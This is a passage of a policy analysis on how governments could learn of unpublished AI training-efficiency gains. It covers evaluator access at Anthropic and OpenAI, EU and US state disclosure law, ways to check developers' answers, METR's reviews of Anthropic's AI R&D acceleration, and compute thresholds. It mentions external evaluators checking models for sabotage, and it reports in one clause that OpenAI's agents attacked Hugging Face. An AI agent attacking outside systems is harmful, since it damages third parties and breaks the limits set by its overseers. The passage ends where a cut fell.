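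The exclusion of architecture matters most for tracking efficiency. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and latent attention are architecture, so evaluators working at DeepSeek on these terms might have learned about its training with 8-bit numbers but missed those two advances. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architecture after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

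METR has also seen evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on unpublished material, including the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next risk report in November. Such reviews could help governments judge whether a developer's research is speeding up, even if the reviews never identify the methods responsible.

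OpenAI acted later and offered less, signing agreements on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company says assessors receive source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) as each evaluation requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The code for a training run shows which methods it uses. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This is a form of post-training, the stage for which published estimates of efficiency are weakest. But METR is looking for misbehaviour, not efficiency gains, and OpenAI can limit at least Apollo's access to protect intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

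Critics complained that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another term, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The engagements are short, four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. thezvi judges that these arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge, while OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

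According to the same post, OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text. Staff who also knew each model's training compute could use such data to estimate efficiency gains.

The main limitation for a scanning unit is that the evaluators do not work for a government. METR's team at Anthropic is under binding agreements, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. METR works with AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, but neither partnership entitles officials to a developer's secrets, so they can count only on what the evaluators publish.

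Reuters reports that negotiators have discussed stricter terms, including having company employees observe evaluators as they work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. To comply with the second rule, a scanning unit would have to assign different staff to each developer, and someone would still have to compare their findings.

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to keep technical documentation. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents:

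- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- training methods and techniques, with the main design choices and the reasons for them
- the type, origin, amount and selection of training data
- the compute used in training, the training time and the energy consumption.

Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The notice can arrive before training ends, so it is one of the earliest disclosures the law requires, but it covers compute and not method.

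Annex XI documentation could let staff replace Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 with the developers' own figures for compute, parameters and data. The account of the training process might also show whether OpenAI used GPT-4.5 as a teacher for GPT-5. Staff may have to wait for the Grok 4 figures, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

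The documentation might still not show how large an advance is, because Annex XI does not require developers to state how much compute an older method would have needed. A developer could also describe a new optimiser truthfully in a few sentences that reveal little about why it works. The documentation form in the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act requires only a general description of the main stages of training.

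The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess a developer's compliance. It can fine a developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if those answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work and request access to the model, including its source code.

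A developer could object that these powers exist to enforce the Act, not to gather general information about efficiency. The Commission could reasonably reply that it is responsible for keeping the 10^25 threshold up to date, which it can hardly do without knowing how efficient training has become. It could also point out that Article 91 allows requests on behalf of the Act's scientific panel, independent experts whose tasks include advising on which models pose systemic risk. Both arguments seem stronger if the Commission requests specific figures about a particular model.

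Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. This should reassure developers, but staff who want to compare methods over many years might have to keep the calculated gains and delete the descriptions behind them, which would make old figures hard to recheck. The Commission can share confidential information with authorities outside the EU, such as a British or American unit, only where a confidentiality arrangement is in place.

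The information may also be old when it arrives. The duties apply to models on the market, and the Act's recitals generally exclude models that a company uses purely for internal processes. If a developer uses a method internally for six months before releasing a model, and the Commission receives the documentation two months after release, it learns of the method eight months after the developer began using it.

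### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets from both.

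Under California's SB 53, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The law exempts these summaries and reports from public-records requests.

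The quarterly summaries are unusual because they can cover unreleased models. If a developer regarded AI-driven research as a catastrophic risk, officials might infer from its summary that its methods were improving quickly, but the developer would not have to disclose the methods or the compute saved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code of practice, similarly focuses on assessing and reducing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but someone who only knew of a cheaper way to train a model would probably not qualify.

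New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, so it covers much the same companies and also focuses on safety frameworks and incidents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but they will not have to disclose training methods.

Investigations can obtain more information from a company than either law can. California sued OpenAI in November over incidents including its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a court can order a company to produce internal documents. The Federal Trade Commission can also compel evidence, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it has opened an industry-wide probe. Documents from such cases might describe training methods, but investigators collect them to prove violations and could not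 freely pass them to a scanning unit.

### Trade secrets and public-records requests

Under US law, a training method is a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that described a method to officials without a confidentiality agreement could weaken its trade secret claim. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authorisation.

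The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public requests. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. A scanning unit should therefore make that promise in writing before a conversation starts. British law exempts information given in confidence. It also exempts trade secrets, but for these officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure. EU rules on access to documents protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours release.

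These exemptions protect a description of a method better than they protect the conclusions staff draw from it. If a unit reported that training had become 6x more efficient, and outsiders could account for 3x from published research, they could infer that the unit had learned of another 2x in private. Rivals would then know there was a large saving to look for. The unit could publish a wider range or delay the figure, but either would make it less useful to the people who rely on it.

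### Antitrust limits

Competition law becomes a problem when one developer's information reaches another. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrain competition, and courts can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information as part of such an agreement or as unlawful in itself. A developer that tells only the government about a method has made no agreement with a rival. The risk would come from joint meetings where developers compared costs and training plans, or from staff who passed details from one company to another.

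Staff would therefore talk to developers separately and share only combined findings. But there are so few frontier developers that an average may conceal little. Suppose a unit reports that two developers achieved an average gain of 4x. The developer that achieved 3x can work out that its rival achieved 5x. If the average covered five developers, each could calculate only the average of the other four.

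Congress created an antitrust exemption in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats, but the exemption did not cover training methods. Companies that want more certainty can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

### Developers abroad

The AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market wherever they are based, and most of those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A Chinese developer selling a model in Europe therefore has the same documentation duties as an American one. If the Chinese developer has no assets or staff in Europe, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine. The Commission could order the model off the market, but that would do little to stop people using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. A developer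 that keeps its models within China, or uses them only internally, is effectively beyond the Act's reach.

The US agreements announced so far are with American companies and their subsidiaries, and the US government has no practical way to compel a developer in China to share information. Technical reports remain the best source on companies such as DeepSeek, but the companies could stop publishing them.

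### Which channels could reveal an efficiency advance

| Channel | Who tells whom | How often | Main confidentiality terms | Are training methods covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Developers that sign tell the US Commerce Department | Mostly around model releases | Agreements and federal trade-secret law | Not listed, but discussion is possible |
| AISI | Developers that agree tell the UK government | Weekly during OpenAI's 2025 testing | Agreements and exemptions from information requests | Not in OpenAI's published account |
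| Executive Order 14409 | Participating developers tell US agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms | No |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic tells METR | Continuing access | Binding agreements and limited redactions | Partly; architecture is off limits |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI tells four organisations | Short pilots | Redactions and limits on using staff interviews | Partly, within an agreed scope |
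| EU AI Act | Companies on the EU market tell the Commission | Documentation on request; notice of systemic risk within two weeks | Article 78 | Yes |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers tell California | Risk summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Exemption from public-records requests | No |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers will tell New York | Incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Redaction of trade secrets from published documents | No |

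The Commission currently has the clearest legal power to obtain details of an unpublished advance, provided the developer has used it in a model on the EU market. Evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI might see an advance earlier but could not pass the details to officials. Officials can expect safety summaries, incident reports or access to models under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the June 2026 order. They learn little from the EU's two-week notice beyond the fact that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP.

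A British or American scanning unit would have to rely on developers' consent. It could begin by asking them to add training efficiency to the subjects they already discuss with AISI or CAISI, which would probably need no new law. Developers would have little reason to agree unless the unit could promise to keep the information secret and explain why the government needed it.

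## What staff would ask developers, and how they would check the answers

Developers are more likely to discuss training efficiency if the questions are few and predictable, and if they can answer without revealing their methods. Staff could ask every developer the same six questions, perhaps every three months, and send the questions in writing beforehand.

| Question | An answer that would be enough | What staff would learn |
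|---|---|---|
| How much compute would you need now to reproduce the best model you had a year ago? | A fraction with a range, such as "a fifth to a quarter" | The overall efficiency gain |
| What were your largest gains since we last met? | A size and a type for each (data, architecture, optimiser, number format or post-training) | Whether the parts fit the total |
| How large were the runs in which you tested each gain? | The largest run to the nearest power of ten, and whether the gain rose or fell with size | Whether the gain is likely to hold near the threshold |
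| What worked in small runs and failed in large ones? | A count for each type of method | How far to discount published claims |
| What gains do you expect over the next year? | A range that the developer thinks has an 80 per cent chance of containing the result | Early warning, and later a test of the developer's judgement |
| Who else probably knows about each gain? | "Published", "at least one rival" or "only us", with a reason | How soon others could catch up |

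A developer could truthfully give very different answers to the question about last year's model. Distilling a newer model might reproduce the old scores with a thirtieth of the original compute, while training from scratch would take a quarter. Staff therefore have to specify the tests, the compute allowed per answer and whether the training total includes teacher models. They should also ask how the developer got its figure. Few companies would retrain an old flagship model just to find out, so most answers will be extrapolations from smaller runs.

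Staff can settle some of this before meeting developers. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it asked the company to fill in a written checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers, but a written reply still commits a company to a claim. Before talks about efficiency, a developer might confirm that it has no stronger unreleased model, that its compute totals include restarted runs, and that it tuned the old method in each comparison as thoroughly as the new one.

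The forecasts let staff grade a developer over time. If a company gives 20 such ranges in a year, about 16 should contain the result. If ten or fewer do, staff should treat the company's next ranges as too narrow, because bad luck alone is unlikely to produce so many misses (the chance is about 0.3 per cent if the forecasts are independent). The weakness of this test is that the developer also supplies most of the results.

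### Why ratios and ranges can be enough

Officials who maintain a compute threshold need to know how far the compute requirement has fallen and how soon others will benefit, and they can learn much of this without knowing how a method works. Suppose a developer says that last year's model would now take a fifth to a quarter of the compute, and lists three main gains of 1.6x, 1.4x and 1.3x. Those multiply to 2.9x, which leaves a plausible 1.4x to 1.7x for smaller improvements. If the listed gains multiplied to 12x, staff would ask whether the gains overlapped or the developer had understated the total.

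A range reveals less than an exact figure, and staff lose little accuracy by accepting one. If a developer says its yearly gain lies between 4x and 8x, staff can use a middle value of about 5.7x and be wrong by a factor of at most 1.41. Ho's range for the yearly rate, based on public evidence, is much wider, at 2x to 50x. The uncertainty grows if staff only ask for the gain over last year's model, since three yearly answers of 4x to 8x put the total anywhere between 64x and 512x. Staff can avoid this by also asking every year for the gain over one fixed older model, and accepting a twofold range for the whole period.

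To find out whether two companies have discovered the same method, or whether it appeared in a paper two years ago, someone has to see a description of the method as well as a ratio. A staff member could read the description at the developer's office and take away only the size of the gain, its type and a note on whether the method is already public.

### Reasons to misreport

A developer may want the government to think its methods are better or worse than they are. The table lists the pattern each motive would probably produce and an innocent explanation for the same pattern.

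| Motive | Pattern in the answers | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a secret | The listed gains multiply to much less than the total, and the developer is vague about the rest | Many small improvements |
| Avoiding a lower threshold | The total falls just short of a level that would prompt action, or the old model in the comparison was unusually efficient | Caution about extrapolating |
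| Impressing investors | The developer quotes its best result on one test, reports no failures and has tested only in small runs | A real breakthrough that it has not yet tried at scale |
| Burdening rivals | The developer insists that everyone knows its methods but names no paper or model that uses them | Methods do spread quickly through job moves and conversation |

The size of a company's models partly determines which motive is stronger. If a developer trains all its models with more than 10^26 FLOP, cutting the threshold to 10^25 would add nothing to its duties and could bring smaller competitors under the rule, so it would risk little by exaggerating its efficiency gains. A developer that sells many models trained with 3 x 10^25 FLOP has a reason to understate its gains, because the lower threshold would cover those models.

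Executives at a company preparing to sell shares may want to describe rapid progress to investors and modest progress to regulators. Staff should compare the confidential answers with the company's public claims, especially those in a share prospectus, because a false statement there can lead to lawsuits.

### Checks on the answers

Because every developer answers the same questions, staff can compare the answers and look for outliers. Suppose four companies report yearly gains of 4x to 6x and a fifth reports 2x, although its models are as capable as the others' and took about as much compute. Either that company has left something out or it was already ahead a year ago, and its earlier answers should help staff tell which. Comparison won't reveal misreporting if all the companies skew their answers in the same direction, as they might if they all wanted to keep the threshold where it is.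 And if company A says that company B uses a method that B hasn't listed, staff can't ask B about it without revealing what A told them. Staff could avoid this by giving every developer the same long list of method types and asking it to mark each one as used or unused.

Compute records can show that a developer has exaggerated an efficiency gain by undercounting the compute in its new run. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 x 10^14 operations a second, performs about 4.1 x 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. If a developer reports 10^25 FLOP for a run that used the whole cluster for 60 days, either it has left out about three quarters of the compute or the chips were working far below that speed. Invoices from a cloud company are better evidence than the developer's own logs. But records of the new run cannot show how much compute the old method would have needed, so a developer can hand over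 accurate records and still hide a real gain.

Staff can also use released models to check whether a company is understating its progress. If a company says its methods have barely improved and then releases a much more capable model trained with the same compute, staff have good reason to doubt the claim. If they have the real compute figure, they can calculate the unexplained gain far more precisely than outsiders can. They still need reliable tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

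Testing released models also gives staff no direct information about stronger ones that a company keeps to itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, describes an unreleased Anthropic model that was only about a month of progress ahead on the company's general index of test scores. But it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Staff who had only the general scores might have missed the improvement most likely to speed up research.

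The most direct test of a stated gain is to reproduce it on site, so that the method never leaves the building. Staff choose three sizes of run, and the developer's engineers train a model with the old method and another with the new one at each size while staff watch. At 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, the six runs would take about 154,000 hours on the same chips, or about $530,000 at the 2024 rental price of $3.44 an hour. Staff should check the old method against the company's logs from the previous year, because a developer that wanted to exaggerate the gain could tune the old method badly. A developer that wanted to hide a gain could instead supply a weakened version of the new method. To catch that, staff could restart the real training run from a saved checkpoint, repeat a few hours of it and see whether the results match the original log. Reproduction can't confirm that a gain persists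 at 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the largest test, or reveal a method that nobody mentioned.

Interviews with individual researchers might reveal methods that a company has left off its list. Staff should choose the researchers themselves and talk to them without managers present. Suppose 10 of a company's 200 researchers know about an omitted method. If staff interview 15 researchers at random, there is about a 55 per cent chance that at least one of them knows about it, and that person still has to mention it. Interviews are also good for learning about failures and how well a method really works. They are poor at measuring the size of a gain, because a researcher may know only one part of the training process.

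Whistleblowing is the only check that could expose a secret known to a handful of people, but staff can't arrange for it to happen. Under US law, someone can legally give an official a trade secret in confidence if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Knowingly making a material false statement to federal officials is a crime even in voluntary talks, so a researcher who reported that the company had lied to staff would probably be protected, while one who only thought the government should know about an efficiency gain probably would not. The EU AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, which could include a misleading answer to the Commission. A developer could remove much of the doubt by agreeing in writing that any employee may speak to the unit.

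The hardest case would be a method that few employees know about and that the developer uses only in an unreleased model. Compute records should at least show that a large run took place. Staff could then ask which model it produced and request access to test it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 work at Anthropic is the closest real test of these checks. METR was studying how far AI speeds up research, not how much compute each new method saves, but it also had to judge a company's confidential claims about itself.

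In May 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it entirely.

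METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own test results. Staff in a scanning unit should likewise judge a figure separately from the evidence for it, since a developer can give poor evidence for a correct figure. If they record only that they accept the figure, they may later rely on the same poor evidence for a figure that is wrong.

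METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews. They saw data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

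METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability scale. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump without a lasting change in the rate.

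The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

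That range becomes much wider when converted into an efficiency gain. Suppose Anthropic's training compute and the efficiency of its methods had each been growing 3x a year, contributing equally to its progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so the whole increase would have to come from efficiency. For overall progress to double, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast as before, or 3^3 = 27x a year. An acceleration of 1.3 would imply about 6x a year, and an acceleration of 3 would imply 243x. The equal split is an assumption, and better test scores may not carry over to every capability that a rule covers. METR's finding is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's methods were improving faster, but officials could not use it to set a threshold. To set one, staff would have to ask how much compute it would now take to match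 last year's model.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees gave much higher estimates, saying in informal polls in October that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast. An earlier Anthropic survey of 130 employees had given a median of 4x, and The Decoder reports that the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

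Outsiders have also tried to infer the speed of research from the amount of code Anthropic produces. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code was equally good, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

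METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times over eleven weeks of access as it received more detail. A unit that planned to rely on a two-hour meeting every three months would have even more reason to be cautious.

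### Redactions and replies

The terms of the November assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

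Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that details of what drove the speedup were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable and would apply equally to anything a scanning unit published. It applies less to a confidential report to officials, who could see the evidence without passing it to competitors.

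METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had made commitments that depended on whether AI was letting it make two years of progress in one. By the time that happened, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In the public version, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In the private version, its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

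In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, they also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

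Both a company trying to avoid a trigger at two and an honest company with an estimate of 1.97 could be expected to report a figure just below two. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and it gave METR both versions, which allowed METR to compare them. A scanning unit should ask for the internal estimate and its range, and never accept only an answer of "above" or "below".

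Other readers drew stronger conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. He also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company to see the full evidence. Naam is more sceptical of AI progress, and argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that standard tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real work. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released comparable detail. METR lists AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers as a reason its estimate may be too high.

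### Leaks

If the unit wrote down every developer's methods, its files would be a more valuable target than any one company's. Suppose five developers each have a different secret that makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and the gains are independent. If one of them obtained the unit's files, the other four secrets would make its training about five times as efficient. The leak would also weaken the compute threshold that the unit exists to protect, especially if the files reached developers outside the country.

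METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and later someone systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case. A government unit known to hold the secrets of several frontier developers would probably attract more determined attackers, including foreign intelligence services.

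The best protection against theft is to collect less. A thief would learn much less if staff read descriptions only on developers' premises and stored only ratios, types and dates. Some of those records would still be useful to a competitor. For example, a list of methods that failed in large runs could save a rival many millions of dollars in experiments, which is a good reason to record failures only as counts. The drawback of collecting less, as with the EU's deletion rule, is that old figures become hard to recheck.

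### Staff who leave for developers

Staff also remember what they learn, and the developers they question are the employers most likely to offer them jobs. Someone who has spent two years learning which methods work at five companies would be very useful to any of them. Former US federal employees face limits on representing a new employer before the government in matters they once handled, but those limits don't stop them from training models. A confidentiality agreement that continues after employment would help, although it is hard to prove that an engineer's good idea came from a former job. A paid waiting period before joining a developer would help more, because efficiency advances lose value quickly. If methods improve 3x a year, ordinary progress matches a secret 1.5x improvement in less than five months.

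Staff may be reluctant to challenge a company they hope to join. US federal employees must withdraw from matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, but that rule does not cover people who are only considering a job there. The unit could have two people conduct each interview and change the pairs regularly, though more people would then learn each company's secrets.

### Dependence on goodwill

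A unit that relies on developers' consent could not count on getting the same terms each time. The terms METR got varied even within one company over a few weeks. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a company with a veto can influence a review without using it, if reviewers soften their criticism in the hope of being invited back.

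Staff would face similar pressure whenever they had to report that a cooperative company's answers were inconsistent. They could reduce it by maintaining a separate estimate based only on public evidence, so that if one developer stopped cooperating, officials would still have an estimate, though with a wider range. They could also agree with all developers in advance that the unit may name any company that declines a question or refuses a check. Naming a company would not produce the missing answer, but officials would at least know that it was missing. METR had a similar right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

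## How the findings would change compute thresholds

An estimate of algorithmic progress changes a rule only if officials act on it. Staff combine the public and private evidence, state how uncertain the result is and recommend a threshold. Officials with the legal power to change the rule then decide whether to do so and tell developers when any new threshold will apply.

### From two estimates to one threshold

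Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability. A year later, published research implies that the compute needed for that capability has fallen 3x, while private disclosures imply 10x. Staff would lower the threshold to 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP based on the public evidence alone, or to 10^25 based on the private evidence alone. If they trust the two equally, they can average them on a logarithmic scale by taking the square root of 3 x 10, which gives a fall of about 5.5x and a threshold of about 1.8 x 10^25.

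A logarithmic scale suits gains that multiply, and it gives staff the same answer whether they average the two gains or the two thresholds. With ordinary averaging, the mean of 3x and 10x is 6.5x, which implies a threshold of 1.5 x 10^25, but the mean of the two thresholds is 2.2 x 10^25. If staff gave the private evidence twice the weight of the public evidence, the fall on the logarithmic scale would be 6.7x and the threshold 1.5 x 10^25. They should not multiply the two figures to get 30x, because the developers who report 10x already use the published methods.

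Averaging makes sense only if the two figures are competing estimates of the same quantity. But 10x may be correct for one developer with an unpublished advance and 3x for everyone else, in which case the average of 5.5x would be wrong for every developer. A threshold of 3.3 x 10^25 would then be about right for the others, and officials could deal separately with the developer that has the advance. Staff can often tell which case applies from what developers say about who else knows of each gain.

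The estimate also becomes outdated while officials deliberate. If the new rule takes effect a year after staff finish their work, and the compute requirement falls by another factor of three in that time, the right threshold on that date is about 6 x 10^24. Staff should therefore recommend a threshold for the date the rule takes effect and state the rate of progress they assumed.

Developers need notice before a threshold is lowered because a company may be halfway through a training run of 5 x 10^25 FLOP when the threshold drops below that figure. Officials could exempt runs already under way, but developers would then have a reason to start large runs early. If the rule requires only notification and testing, it is simpler to cover every model released after a set date. Three months' notice would matter little at the 3x annual rate, because the compute needed for a given capability would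 fall only another 1.3x in that time, but at the 16x rate it would halve.

### The costs of setting it too high or too low

If a threshold is too high, developers can train dangerous models without telling anyone. Hooker (2024) warns in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that such a threshold becomes "decorative". If a threshold is too low, companies with harmless models have to meet pointless requirements, and officials have more reports to read.

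Staff can show officials how much the answer depends on which error is worse. Suppose they are 80 per cent confident that the true fall is between 2x and 15x, with 5.5x as the middle value, and that the cost of an error grows in proportion to its size on a logarithmic scale. If the errors also follow a bell curve on that scale, the best threshold is the one that satisfies

P(true requirement is below the threshold) = L / (L + H)

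where L is the cost of setting the threshold too low by a given factor and H is the cost of setting it too high by the same factor.

| Relative cost of the errors | Accepted chance that the threshold is too high | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Too high is four times as costly | 20% | 9.4 x 10^24 |
| Equal | 50% | 1.8 x 10^25 |
| Too low is four times as costly | 80% | 3.5 x 10^25 |

The judgement about how bad each error is moves the threshold slightly more than the choice between public and private evidence does. Staff can supply the range of uncertainty, but officials or legislators have to make that judgement. It depends largely on what the rule requires. An unnecessary notification is a small burden on a company, so a low threshold for notification is easy to defend, but an unnecessary ban could end a project.

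Heim and Koessler suggest two further adjustments in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer, because better post-training may make a model more capable after release. The threshold also needs to fall no faster than the compute required for a given capability, and it could fall more slowly if defences improve. If only a stronger model that needs twice the compute would then be dangerous, the threshold in the example would be 3.7 x 10^25 instead of 1.8 x 10^25.

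### Evidence that officials cannot publish

In the example, outsiders can find evidence for a 3x fall, but officials act as if it were 5.5x. A company with a model trained on 2 x 10^25 FLOP could reasonably ask why it now has to comply. US courts generally expect an agency to publish the technical basis of a proposed rule so that companies can comment on it, and the EU treaties require legal acts to state their reasons. A legislature has more freedom, but most of its members would still have to vote on a number without seeing the basis for it.

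The new threshold could reveal the private estimate, just as a published efficiency figure could. Anyone who knows that staff gave the two figures equal weight can square 5.5 and divide by 3 to recover the 10x. Rounding the threshold to 2 x 10^25 hides little, since the same calculation then gives 8.3x. Officials could instead use only coarse steps, such as 10^25, 3 x 10^25 and 10^26. The nearest step in the example is 3 x 10^25, which is close to what the public evidence alone supports. Choosing it would reveal nothing, but the private evidence would then have had no effect on the rule.

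When the gap between the public and private estimates is modest, officials would probably do best to base the threshold on public evidence and use private evidence to decide how soon to review it. Staff could also use private evidence to choose which published methods to test in larger runs, and publish the results. When the gap is large, independent experts could examine the confidential material and report only whether they agree with the proposed threshold. METR did something similar at Anthropic, and the public had to trust much of its judgement.

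### The European Union's powers

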